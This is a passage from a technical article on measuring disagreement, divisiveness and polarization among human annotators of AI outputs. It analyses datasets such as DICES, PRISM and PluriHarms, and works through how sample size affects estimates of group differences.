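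The even mix scores well above 0 because the answers themselves define the groups. People who prefer *a* to *b* are also more likely to prefer *a* to *c*, so *a* scores higher among them even when there are no camps. The expected score for an even mix of *m* responses is (*m* + 1)/(3(*m* − 1)), or 0.67 for three responses and 0.43 for eight. Colley and colleagues give 1/(*m* − 1), which would be 0.5 for three, but that figure counts only the choice between *a* and *b*, not its link with the other choices.

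The exponent matters when a minority is small. In one of Colley and colleagues' examples, ten people rank six items. Nine put item *b* first and one puts it last. Item *a* is second for five people and second to last for the other five. With an exponent of 0, *b* is more divisive than *a* (1 against 0.49), but with an exponent of 1, *a* is more divisive (0.41 against 0.36). An exponent of 0 can therefore reveal a response that a single annotator strongly objects to, but it can just as easily highlight one person's mistake.

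Navarrete and colleagues introduced the version with an exponent of 0. Endriss (2026), in *On the Difficulty of Measuring Divisiveness of Proposals under Ranked Preferences*, reports that they used it in two online experiments during the 2022 presidential campaigns in France and Brazil. Participants gave their preferences among policy proposals from the parties' manifestos, and the researchers looked for the most divisive proposals as well as the most popular ones. Identifying divisive proposals can show which ones need further debate or what prevents a consensus. Endriss considers the analysis insightful but sees no reason to think that this measure is the only valid one or the best one.

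### Requirements that conflict

Endriss asks what any method for selecting the most divisive items should satisfy. Three of his requirements are central to the conflicts he found:

- **Position Unanimity.** An item that everyone puts in the same position is not among the most divisive, unless everyone gives the same ranking.
- **Pareto Efficiency.** An item is not among the most divisive if everyone prefers some other particular item to it.
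- **Clone Consistency.** Two items are clones if they are next to each other in everyone's ranking. If one of them is among the most divisive together with an item that is not its clone, the other clone must be too.

Position Unanimity conflicts with Pareto Efficiency. Suppose that half the people rank *abc* and half rank *acb*. Pareto Efficiency excludes *b* and *c*, because everyone prefers *a* to both. Position Unanimity excludes *a*, because everyone puts it first, so no item is left to select.

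Position Unanimity also conflicts with Clone Consistency if the method treats all people alike (anonymity) and all items alike (neutrality). If one person ranks *abc* and another ranks *cba*, Position Unanimity excludes *b*, which both rank second. By symmetry, the method must then select both *a* and *c*. But *a* and *b* are clones while *a* and *c* are not, so Clone Consistency requires *b* as well.

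Position Unanimity also rules out a natural way of deriving an item's divisiveness from a polarization index for the whole population. The method moves the item to the top of everyone's ranking and calculates how much polarization remains. The less that remains, the more divisive the item is taken to be. If half the people rank the items *abc* and half rank them *cba*, moving any item to the top leaves the other two in opposite orders. Any index that ignores the items' names therefore rates *b* as divisive as *a* and *c*, even though everyone ranks *b* second. Endriss suggests that such a method fails to distinguish being divisive from making other items look divisive.

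Divisiveness can still be a useful measure, but these results force a choice about which requirements to keep. Pareto Efficiency is the easiest to give up for analysing disagreement. It suits a search for popular proposals that need more debate, whereas a developer may want to know about a divisive response even if everyone prefers another one. Clone Consistency is appealing because models often produce nearly identical responses, which should receive similar scores. But in a list of three, being neighbours is weak evidence of similarity, since any two responses are neighbours in four of the six possible rankings. Endriss also considers a weaker version of this requirement promising. The measure from Colley and colleagues gives a score of 0 to an item that everyone ranks in the same position, but it violates Clone Consistency in the example above.

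The variance of an item's positions is simpler to calculate, but Endriss rejects it. Suppose one person ranks five items *abcde* and another ranks them *badce*. Both put *e* last, so its variance is 0. If 120 more people join, one for each possible ranking, *e* has the highest variance. Together, the new rankings treat every item alike, so they should not change which item is most divisive. But they pull every item's average position towards the middle, and the two original positions of *e* are, taken together, further from its average than those of any other item.

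### What a Bradley–Terry score hides

Developers often collect choices between two responses instead of full rankings, and use them to train a Bradley–Terry reward model. The best-fitting scores depend only on which pairs people compared and how often each response won. If people compare all three pairs equally often, *a*, *b* and *c* get identical scores in the even mix, in the two camps, and in a population where nobody has a preference and everyone chooses at random.

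In the population with two camps, *a*, *b* and *c* have equal scores, even though *b* is everyone's second choice and *a* and *c* are each the last choice of half the people. A developer who wanted to avoid giving anyone their least preferred response would choose *b*, but couldn't identify it from the scores. Finding out whether people would consider *b* acceptable requires approvals or ratings.

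The model can even miss clear majorities. If the three camps rank the responses *abc*, *bca* and *cab*, two thirds of people prefer *a* to *b*, two thirds prefer *b* to *c*, and two thirds prefer *c* to *a*. Each response wins half of its comparisons, so all the scores are equal and the model predicts a 50–50 split on every pair. The raw shares for each pair show this mistake, but they cannot distinguish coin-tossers, the even mix and the two camps. If each person answers only one question, all three populations produce independent 50–50 answers, so no statistic can tell them apart and the developer has to collect more information from each person.

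**Repeated questions** show whether people have stable preferences. Let *q* be the chance that a particular person chooses response A each time they see the same pair, and let *p* be the average of *q* over everyone. Two answers from the same person differ with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), and answers from two people drawn at random differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Subtracting the average of the former from the latter gives

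$$2p(1-p)-\overline{2q(1-q)} = 2\,\text{Var}(q)$$

This splits the variance into within-group and between-group parts, with each person treated as a group. Suppose that answers split 50–50 overall and that people change their answer 20% of the time when asked again. Two randomly chosen people then disagree 50% of the time, so the difference is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The variance between people is half of that, 0.15, which is 60% of the total variance of 0.25. This share would be 0% if everyone answered by tossing a coin and 100% if nobody ever changed their answer.

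The second question should come some time after the first, because people who remember their earlier answer may repeat it. Swapping the positions of the two responses also helps, because someone who always picks the response on the left will then contradict themselves every time instead of looking perfectly consistent.

Two answers per person still do not establish that there are camps. People would change their answer about a third of the time if *q*, each person's probability of choosing A, were spread evenly from 0 to 1, but also if there were two equal camps, one choosing A 21% of the time and the other 79%. Consistent answers also do not prove that a preference is strong, because a person may choose the same response every time for a trivial reason.

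**Strength ratings** address this last problem by recording how much better each person finds the preferred response. On a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle, 100 nearly indifferent people might split 0, 25, 50, 25 and 0, while two firm camps would split 50, 0, 0, 0 and 50. The average is a tie in both cases, so the developer needs the whole histogram. The measures for two camps on a rating scale then apply, and Koudenburg and colleagues' index suits this scale well because it has a neutral point. On that index, the nearly indifferent group scores 14% as high as the firm camps. However, one person's "much better" may be another's "slightly better", and a single rating doesn't show whether the person would give it again.

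**When the same people judge several pairs**, their choices show whether one choice helps to predict another. With three responses, a person can choose *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a*, a cycle that no ranking allows. People who follow a firm ranking never produce a cycle, while people who choose by coin toss produce one a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. The next table compares large populations in which every person judges all three pairs.

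| | Coin-tossers | Even mix of firm rankings | Two firm camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split on each pair | 50–50 | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| Bradley–Terry scores | All equal | All equal | All equal |
| People who repeat their answer | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| People whose choices form a cycle | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Average number of pairs on which two people differ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Variance of that number | 0.75 | 0.92 | 2.25 |

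Repeating questions and checking for cycles (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) distinguishes people who choose at random from people with firm rankings, but only the variance in disagreement across pairs of people clearly distinguishes two camps from an even mix of rankings. This applies the idea behind Flache and Macy's polarization measure to comparisons.

The pairs can come from different prompts. If some people consistently prefer refusals and others consistently prefer compliance, their choices on one prompt will help predict their choices on the next. The distance between two people depends only on whether they chose the same response, so an analyst can detect such camps without knowing what the responses have in common. To explain the camps, the analyst has to examine the responses.

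People need to judge the same pairs for their choices to be compared directly. If each annotator judges 10 pairs drawn at random from a pool of 1,000, two annotators share only 0.1 pairs on average, and usually share none. A developer who wants varied training data can still give all annotators a small common set of pairs, with a few repeats, and draw the rest at random.

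## Annotators who judge AI output

Annotators may disagree about a model's response for at least four reasons. Someone may have made an error, such as overlooking a sentence. The item may be ambiguous, so that annotators interpret it differently. They may hold different values. Or some may have no settled preference, so their answer depends on when they are asked.

Chua and colleagues illustrate ambiguity with the question of when Malaysia became independent. A model could answer 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. Two annotators who choose different years may agree about the history, and an answer that explains both dates might satisfy both. As an example of disagreement about values, Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49% supported privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and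 indigenous peoples) and 48% supported equal treatment regardless of race and religion. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia supported equal treatment. A clearer question would probably not remove that disagreement.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Error | People correct their answer on a second look, or hurried annotators account for most of the disagreement | Improve the instructions or exclude careless annotators |
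| Ambiguity | Disagreement is concentrated on certain items and shrinks when the question becomes more specific | Reword the item or accept several responses |
| Differing values | Each person's answers are stable, fit their answers to related items and survive clarification | Keep the disagreement in the data and decide how to weigh it |
| No settled preference | The same person's answers change with time, wording or order | Give the answers less weight |

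Several of the four explanations can apply to the same item, and one answer per person is not enough to tell them apart. Values may vary by group, such as age band or country, but two people of the same age and nationality can still hold firm and opposite views.

Ghafouri and colleagues base their account of unsettled preferences on decades of survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers on several political issues were only weakly correlated over time. Researchers call an answer from someone with no real opinion a *non-attitude*. A *constructed preference* is one a person forms while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, people choose differently when they read "90% survival rate" instead of "10% mortality rate". Constructed preferences still carry some information, since a person who picks response A in 75% of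 contexts has a weak preference for A.

Asking the same question later, rewording it or changing the order of the options can reveal unstable answers, but these tests don't detect annotators who consistently understand the question differently from one another. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each would give stable answers, and their disagreement would look like a difference in values. Interviews can uncover these different interpretations, as can statistical tests of whether an item works differently in different groups.

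### When the same person answers twice

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable answers in PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets that record who gave each rating. PRISM, published in 2024, contains scores for chatbot responses from about 1,500 participants from 75 countries. PluriHarms contains the harmfulness ratings from Li and colleagues. Ghafouri and colleagues called a pair of very similar items inconsistent if the same person's scores for them differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

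Both figures should be interpreted cautiously. The PluriHarms comparisons involve only seven pairs of prompts, and in four pairs one prompt was meant to be more harmful, so different scores were reasonable. The three pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent are a better test. In 281 comparisons of these pairs, the scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a similar request that mentioned maximizing power output.

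The PRISM figures are hard to reconcile. Ghafouri and colleagues report an average difference of 23.7 points over all pairs. If four fifths of the pairs differ by less than 15 points, the rest would have to differ by almost 60 on average. Yet the 44 inconsistent pairs with the same prompt, response and model differed by only 35.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of those 44 inconsistent pairs as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as failures of the task, such as careless reading, and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one case, a person scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers report that every inconsistency on generic content, such as greetings, was a non-attitude. But they used the content to tell non-attitudes from constructed preferences, so this result follows largely from their definitions.

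The PluriHarms figures allow a rough estimate of how much disagreement is stable. A person's two scores differ by an average of 16.3 points, with a standard deviation of 21.9, so the mean squared difference is 16.3² + 21.9², or about 745. Half of that, about 373, estimates the variance within a person. If the ratings of a prompt were spread evenly from 0 to 100, their total variance would be about 833. Changes within people would then account for at most 45% of it, and probably less, because some of the paired prompts differed in meaning. On prompts with less disagreement, these changes would account for a larger share.

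Ghafouri and colleagues argue that unstable answers do not largely cancel out over many annotators, as random errors around a person's true view would. Their evidence is that the less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts as 13 points less harmful on average. Removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

Part of that link may come from the scale. Someone who rates every prompt above 85 cannot produce a 15-point difference, however carelessly they answer, so people who rate everything as very harmful will look consistent. Removing inconsistent annotators would then remove a point of view along with the noise. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics hardly predicted who was inconsistent, but the problem remains because the people removed still rated harm differently. A developer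 could report the results with and without the inconsistent annotators.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone does not explain unstable answers, because inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with wording and content. They accept the objection that existing models could give each annotator and item its own error rate, but argue that different causes need different remedies. For example, rewording a question helps if the question is unclear but not if a person has no view. They leave open whether filtering or weighting by consistency would improve a reward model.

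### The DICES safety ratings

Testing whether disagreement follows group lines requires many raters per item and information about who they are. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides both. People tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies in conversations of up to five turns, and other people then judged its last reply. Each conversation has dozens of raters, compared with three to five in most annotation tasks.

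| | DICES-350 | DICES-990 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 350 | 990 |
| Raters recruited | 123, all in the United States | 173, in the United States and India |
| Raters flagged as unreliable | 19 | 13 |
| Total ratings | 43,050 | 72,104 |
| Ratings per conversation | 123 | About 73 |
| Ratings per conversation without flagged raters | 104 | About 67 |
| Safety questions | 16 | 24 |

Published counts of ratings per conversation in DICES-990 differ. Aroyo and colleagues give 60 to 70, which fits the number without the flagged raters, if those raters gave as many ratings each as the others. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark that reuses the data, gives an average of 72 responses per question, which fits the number with the flagged raters included. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos swap the two datasets in their overview table and list the total ratings as numbers of comments, but a second table in their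 paper has the datasets the right way round.

In DICES-350, each rater answered questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and policy violations. Aroyo and colleagues counted a conversation as unsafe for a rater who answered "yes" to any of the 16 questions. This rule makes the overall label sensitive to occasional mistakes. A rater who wrongly answered "yes" to each question 1% of the time, independently, would label about 15% of safe conversations as unsafe. The rule can also hide disagreement, because two raters who object to a reply for unrelated reasons both count as calling it unsafe.

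After removing the flagged raters, Aroyo and colleagues found that just over 60% of the labels were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". Two labels drawn at random from the whole dataset would therefore differ about half the time. Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreement on the same item with that chance level. It is between about 0.15 and 0.22 within racial groups, which implies that two raters from the same group labelled the same conversation differently roughly 40% to 45% of the time.

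Error explains some of this disagreement. Aroyo and colleagues removed raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label, but the remaining raters still disagreed often. The filter may also have removed sincere raters, since someone who labels every conversation safe might believe they all are.

Comparing the raters with experts does not settle the matter either. In-house safety experts disagreed with the raters' majority on 34% of conversations. On 30%, only the experts said unsafe, and on 4%, only the majority did. The experts may have noticed dangers that others missed. But they also write the guidelines that raters follow, so they may have applied company policy where the raters applied their own standards. The explanations accompanying the expert labels could help distinguish these possibilities.

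### Agreement within and across groups

With Krippendorff's alpha as the measure of agreement, the group association index from Prabhakaran and colleagues for a group *g* and the other raters *h* is

$$\text{GAI}_g = \frac{1-D_o^{gg}/D_e^{gg}}{1-D_o^{gh}/D_e^{gh}}$$

Here $D_o$ and $D_e$ are the observed and expected disagreement, as in alpha, and the superscripts show whether both raters come from the group or only one does.

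To test a result, Prabhakaran and colleagues shuffle the demographic profiles but keep each person's ratings together, so the test accounts for one person's answers being related. The shuffled groups are the same size as the real ones, so small groups do not stand out just because their scores vary more. The test is lenient, however, because the published formula counts only shuffles that are more extreme than the real value on the same side of the median. As a result, about 10% of purely random groups would fall below the usual 5% threshold.

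They found no significant differences by age or gender alone in DICES-350. Among racial groups, only Latine raters had a significantly high index, at 1.14. Combining race and gender produced larger differences:

| Group in DICES-350 | Raters | Agreement within the group | Agreement with others | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
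| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Of the five indexes, only the one for White men remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Asian women agreed with each other less than with other people, which suggests that the category combines people with different views.

The differences look smaller as disagreement rates. Agreement is 0.215 among Latine raters and 0.189 between Latine raters and others. If chance disagreement is about 50% in both comparisons, two Latine raters disagree only about 1 percentage point less often than a Latine and a non-Latine rater, a very small difference compared with the overall disagreement rate of more than 40%. Most of the disagreement in DICES-350 is between people of the same race, so it must come from error, ambiguity, unsettled preferences or values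 that do not follow racial lines.

Group rankings also depend on the measure. By Krippendorff's alpha, White raters are tied for the lowest agreement of any racial group, at 0.145. But Aroyo and colleagues found that White raters agreed significantly more than others when agreement was measured by entropy or by the share who chose the most popular answer. A shared tendency to call conversations safe raises agreement on both of those measures, but alpha corrects for it. Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute White men's high agreement to their strong tendency to choose "safe", which would not by itself raise alpha.

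Prabhakaran and colleagues propose guiding recruitment by the highest index among the groups in each demographic category. They conclude that diversity by race and gender together matters most for this task, and that diversity by age may matter less. But the highest of ten values tends to exceed the highest of three by chance alone, so this rule favours categories with many small groups.

Small groups are an even bigger problem when raters see different items. Prabhakaran and colleagues also studied a dataset of social media comments, in which the 41 raters who identified as neither men nor women had an index of 2.17. Each rater judged one of about 130 batches of 35 comments. If the batches were assigned at random, only about six pairs of these 41 raters would have judged the same comments.

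### Polarization that no group explains

Agreement measures do not distinguish a broad spread of answers from a split into two opposing groups. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos therefore use nDFU, which measures how prominent a second peak is in the distribution of ratings. In their simulated example, men and women rate a misogynistic comment for toxicity. The score is 0.62 for all annotators, but only 0.10 among women and 0.37 among men. Much of the polarization therefore comes from the difference between women and men.

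They ask whether some polarization would remain however the annotators were grouped, including by characteristics that nobody recorded. For each comment, they calculate nDFU for every possible group of at least three annotators and take the lowest score, which they call *inherent polarization*. When a comment has ten or more annotators, they try 1,000 random partitions instead.

The researchers found no inherent polarization in DICES, but they did find it in two datasets of human-written text with five or six annotators per item: Kumar (106,035 comments rated for toxicity) and Sap (626 posts rated for hate speech). They suggest the small panels may have lacked members of a group that would have explained the split.

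Much of this contrast comes from the number of annotators and answer options. Any three people who give the same answer have an nDFU of 0. DICES raters choose among three answers, so any seven of them must include three who agree, and inherent polarization has to be 0. On a five-point scale, 11 people guarantee the same result. But if only five people rate a comment and answer 1, 1, 3, 3 and 5, every group of three scores at least 0.5. The finding is therefore weak evidence about missing groups. A score of 0 also does not mean that a grouping explains the polarization, because almost any large panel includes three people who agree.

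### How apunim attributes polarization to a group

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also introduce a measure for given groups, called apunim. It compares a group's internal polarization with that of random groups of the same size:

1. For each polarized comment, calculate nDFU among the group's members. The average over all comments is $P_{\text{group}}$.
2. Divide each comment's annotators at random into groups of the same sizes as the real ones. For example, if 80 men and 20 women rated it, make random groups of 80 and 20. Calculate nDFU for these groups, repeat this 100 times and average the results to get $P_{\text{random}}$.
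3. Compare the two:

$$\text{apunim} = \frac{P_{\text{group}}-P_{\text{random}}}{1-P_{\text{random}}}$$

Averaging scores comment by comment matters because the direction of polarization can differ between comments. Suppose only men find one comment toxic and only women find another toxic. Pooling the ratings of both comments would make each gender look internally split, even though its members agree about each comment.

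The formula has a problem with its sign. A positive score means the group is *more* split internally than random groups. In the example with the misogynistic comment, large random groups would score about 0.62, like the whole panel. The formula then gives (0.10 − 0.62)/0.38 = −1.37 for women and −0.66 for men. Both are negative because each gender is less split internally than a random group.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos interpret the sign the other way round. They take a positive score for African American annotators as evidence that they disagree with White annotators, and a negative score for Latino annotators as evidence that they disagree among themselves. The apunim software's *Module Documentation* likewise describes a positive score as "increased polarization due to group differences". The formula and this interpretation cannot both be right for the published results.

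DICES-350 allows a rough check of the formula, because Prabhakaran and colleagues measured agreement within the same groups. If the formula is right, groups with positive apunim scores should have lower agreement than expected. This holds for seven of ten groups by age, gender and race, including the only two racial groups with significant apunim scores. This is only weak evidence for the formula, because seven matches out of ten could easily be luck and the two analyses used different labels. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos used only the answers about bias.

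Users of the software can check whether the code follows the formula by running it on made-up data in which two groups oppose each other but members within each group mostly agree. If the scores are negative, it does. Testing the version they plan to use matters because the published results come from version 1.0.2, while the *Apunim* page on PyPI, the standard index of Python packages, offers version 1.0.6.

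### Results for race and gender

The next table gives the scores from the latest version of the paper. An asterisk marks a result with a p-value below 0.05. Brackets show the number of raters for DICES and the number of individual ratings for Sap and Kumar.

| | DICES-350 | DICES-990 | Sap | Kumar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −0.04* (29) | 0.09* (11) | – | 0.21* (356) |
| Asian | 0.07* (26) | 0.01 (53) | – | 0.07 (75) |
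| Latine | 0.00 (22) | −0.13* (16) | – | 0.03 (25) |
| White | −0.02 (30) | −0.12* (27) | 0.00 (1,896) | −0.04 (1,253) |
| Men | −0.02 (61) | 0.03* (82) | 0.09* (1,439) | 0.04 (1,974) |
| Women | 0.02 (62) | −0.02* (88) | −0.24* (877) | −0.04 (2,070) |

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos report the number of ratings rather than raters for every dataset, which can make small groups look large. Their figure of 9,077 for Black raters in DICES-350 equals 29 people times 313 conversations. They must have kept the raters whom Aroyo and colleagues had flagged as unreliable, because only 23 Black raters remained without them. In DICES-990, the results for Black raters come from 11 people, about six per conversation.

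Most of the effects are small. If random groups have an nDFU of 0.50, the score of −0.13 for Latine raters in DICES-990 corresponds to an internal nDFU of 0.43, and the score of 0.03 for men corresponds to 0.51. The largest score for any group, 0.53 for transgender annotators in Kumar, is based on only 31 ratings.

The paper's conclusion that gender and race "consistently explain polarization patterns" is too strong for these numbers. Gender is significant in two of the four datasets and race in three. The score for Black annotators is negative in one dataset and positive in two others. The results also changed between versions of the paper. In an earlier version, the scores for the Sap dataset were significant, at −0.30 for Black annotators and 0.14 for White annotators. In the latest version, the score for White annotators is almost exactly 0 and no score is given for Black annotators.

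The scores for men and women have opposite signs in all four datasets, which means that one gender is more united than random groups and the other more divided. This pattern is real where it is significant, but it doesn't show a conflict between men and women. If they formed two opposing camps, as in the example with the misogynistic comment, both scores would have the same sign, whichever interpretation is correct.

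The unresolved sign matters most for conclusions about particular groups. In Kumar, scores rise steadily from −0.11 for annotators who say religion is not important to them to 0.06 for those who say it is very important, though only the −0.11 is significant. In the earlier version of the paper, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos concluded from a similar trend that very religious annotators agree with each other and disagree with everyone else. According to the formula, however, very religious annotators are the most divided among themselves. A developer who used these scores to recruit annotators or adjust a model could draw the opposite of the correct conclusion.

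### Disagreement in preference comparisons

DICES records judgements of one response at a time, while developers mostly train on comparisons between responses. Prabhakaran and colleagues cite earlier work in which up to 40% of such judgements conflicted. To find out how much of this conflict is systematic, an analyst needs to know who made each comparison and whether they would make it again. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that the same person rarely judges the same output twice in widely used preference datasets.

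The available studies support different explanations for disagreement but don't measure how much each contributes. The disputed comparisons that Zhang and colleagues examined in 2024 point mostly to ambiguity. Repeated scores in PRISM, also from 2024, show that some people's preferences are unsettled. Some of the written reasons that Chua and colleagues collected mention local or cultural considerations, which suggests that values or interpretations differ. Their participants included Malay, Chinese, Indian and indigenous people, but the researchers assigned three people to each prompt at random rather than by background, so the data cannot show whether the disagreement follows ethnic lines.

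A dataset designed for the purpose could separate these sources with the pairwise method. Suppose annotators from two equally large groups judge the same set of comparisons, and repeat some of them a few weeks later:

| Two answers to the same comparison | Chance that they differ |
|---|---|
| From the same person at different times | 20% |
| From two people in the same group | 38% |
| From two people in different groups | 42% |
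| From two people drawn at random | 40% |

Two random people disagree 40% of the time, and people change their own answers 20% of the time when asked again, so half of the variance comes from unstable answers. Drawing both people from the same group lowers disagreement from 40% to 38%, so differences between groups account for 2/40, or 5%, of the variance. The remaining 45% comes from stable differences between people in the same group, which an analyst who compared only the groups would miss.

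That 45% could still come from ambiguity, if people consistently understand the question differently. To check, the developer could ask again with a more specific criterion, such as "more accurate" instead of "better". Any disagreement this removes was probably about the meaning of the question, and the rest is more likely to be about values.

Prabhakaran and colleagues propose having a broad pool of people judge the same items early in a project, then using the results to decide which groups to recruit for the rest. This saves money, but it can miss a group whose views differ only on topics absent from the first batch.

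## How many people must be asked

A small pilot can also make groups look different when they are not. Suppose two groups of five people, each drawn at random from a population split 50–50, answer a yes/no question. The share answering yes is the same in both groups only 25% of the time, and it differs by at least 40 percentage points 34% of the time.

The variance of an average is the variance of a single answer divided by the number of people. For the gap between two separate groups, the variances add up, so the expected squared gap is

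$$\frac{0.25}{5}+\frac{0.25}{5}=0.1$$

although the true gap is 0. A gap in either direction has a positive square, so averaging over many questions does not remove the error. For the between-group share of variance, which chance also inflates, a formula from Mehlhaff gives an expected value of 1/9, or 11%, for two groups of five with no real difference.

Subtracting an estimate of the sampling variance removes the error on average:

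$$(\hat p_1-\hat p_2)^2-\frac{\hat p_1(1-\hat p_1)}{n_1-1}-\frac{\hat p_2(1-\hat p_2)}{n_2-1}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of a sample that says yes and *n* is the sample size. Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* applies the same small-sample correction as for pairwise disagreement. If four of five people say yes in one group and two of five in the other, the squared gap is 0.16 and the correction subtracts 0.04 and 0.06, which leaves 0.06. If three of five say yes in one group and two of five in the other, the result is 0.04 − 0.12 = −0.08. An analyst who averages over many questions should keep the negative values, even though a true squared gap cannot be negative, because replacing them with 0 would bring the bias back. Comparing pairs of people gives the same result without a separate correction, as long as nobody is paired with themselves.

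The corrected figure is still imprecise. With two groups of five and no true gap, its standard deviation on one question is 0.15, larger than the 0.1 bias that the correction removes. Averaging over 100 questions lowers the standard deviation to 0.015, if the errors on different questions are independent.

Without the correction, samples of different sizes are not comparable. If a developer enlarges its panel from five people per group to 50, the expected squared gap between two identical groups falls from 0.1 to 0.01. That drop could be mistaken for growing agreement between the groups.

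### Partisan speech in Congress

The same bias distorted research on how differently Republicans and Democrats speak in the US Congress. *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy, 2019) analysed speeches from 1873 to 2016. It measures partisanship by how well an observer who knows how each party talks could identify a speaker's party from one phrase. Partisanship is the average probability that this observer would assign to the correct party, so it is 0.5 if the parties speak alike and 1 if they never use the same phrases.

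The data contain 508,352 different two-word phrases but only 7,732 speakers. In every session, about 99% of the phrases occurred fewer than 200 times. A phrase that somebody said only once looks perfectly partisan, because only one party used it. Suppose both parties choose at random from the same 1,000 phrases, and the record contains 100 choices by each party. Most of the recorded phrases would appear on one side only, and the raw estimate of partisanship would be about 0.95 instead of the true value of 0.5.

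To check for this bias, Gentzkow and colleagues randomly reassigned party labels to speakers, so that no real difference between the parties remained. The raw estimates stayed far above 0.5 and rose and fell over time much as they did with the real labels. An older index by Jensen and co-authors, which had suggested that polarization was at least as high in the past, also showed differences under shuffled labels.

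Gentzkow and colleagues used two estimators to reduce the bias:

- **The leave-out estimator** assesses each speaker's phrases using only what other speakers said. A phrase that only one person used no longer counts as evidence.
- **The penalized estimator** fits a model of how often people use each phrase, given their party and characteristics such as state and gender. A penalty pulls the effect of party on each phrase towards 0 unless the data clearly support it.

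Both estimators stay close to 0.5 when the labels are shuffled. Gentzkow and colleagues also estimated the partisanship of phrases from four fifths of the speakers and tested it on the rest. Both estimators performed well in this test, but the raw estimates were much too high.

The raw estimates implied that language was no more partisan in recent years than in the past, but the corrected estimates are low and almost flat until the early 1990s, then rise sharply. The estimated probability of correctly guessing a speaker's party from a one-minute speech was 54% in 1873–1875, 57% in 1989–1990 and 73% in 2007–2009.

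Preference data have the same problem when there are many possible answers and few people, for example when annotators explain their choices in their own words. Shuffling the group labels works as a check for any measure of group differences, but it only measures the bias that would exist if the groups did not truly differ. A penalty can make a real difference look too small, and Gentzkow and colleagues found a slight bias in that direction.

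### Raters per item

The standard error is the typical size of the sampling error in an estimate. For a share near 50%, the standard error is 22 percentage points with five people, 11 with 20 and 5 with 100. Halving it requires four times as many people, so each additional person reduces it less than the one before.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos tested how many annotators apunim needs to attribute polarization to a group. For each panel size from three upwards, they drew 30 random samples of annotators and recorded how much the measured polarization varied. Adding annotators beyond about 20 per item brought only marginal gains, and they conclude that 20 are enough. Their evidence for larger panels comes only from the DICES data, because they know of no other dataset with so many annotators per item. They acknowledge that the result may not generalize.

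DICES may also be an easy case, since most of its conversations are not polarized. With 20 annotators per item, a group that makes up a tenth of the panel would have only two members, too few to calculate nDFU, which needs at least three.

### More items or more raters

A developer who can collect 1,000 ratings could ask one person about each of 1,000 items or 20 people about each of 50. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated this choice in *Forest vs Tree*, using answer distributions fitted to real datasets. Model A answered as the human population does, and model B added 30% random noise. They looked for the fewest ratings needed for a statistical test to favour A at the usual 5% threshold.

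| | Comparing majority labels | Comparing full distributions of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of social media comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| DICES-350 | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| D3code (offensiveness, raters from 21 countries) | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |

More raters per item help when the whole distribution matters, whereas more items help when only the majority label does. At 80 ratings per item, 500 ratings cover only about six items. Six items are enough in the simulation because model B is worse in the same way on every item. A real model may fail only on certain topics, which a test with six items would probably miss. The best number of raters per item also depends on the statistic. For full distributions in DICES-350, the p-value was lowest with 80 raters per item, but the confidence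 interval was narrowest with seven.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, reached a similar conclusion for numerical ratings. Five to ten ratings per item were too few for many metrics, and collecting up to 100 could be better than spreading the same budget over more items. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, recommend more than ten raters per item to capture the range of opinion. These three publications come from the same team and rely on related simulations, so they do not independently confirm one another.

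Two other studies found advantages in spreading ratings over more items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tested how well a few people's labels predict the rest of a panel's. In all 15 comparisons, spreading a fixed budget evenly over items worked better than concentrating it, and the difference was significant in 14. In a dataset of emotional speech, the first additional label reduced the prediction error by 0.583 on a logarithmic scale, and the second reduced it by only 0.221.

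These results are compatible because the studies measured different things. One rating per item is enough to estimate overall approval but gives no information about disagreement. Two ratings per item are enough to estimate average disagreement over many items, and with two from each group, an analyst can split that disagreement into within-group and between-group parts. Finding out whether a single item divides people into camps takes dozens of ratings of that item.

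### The same people on many items

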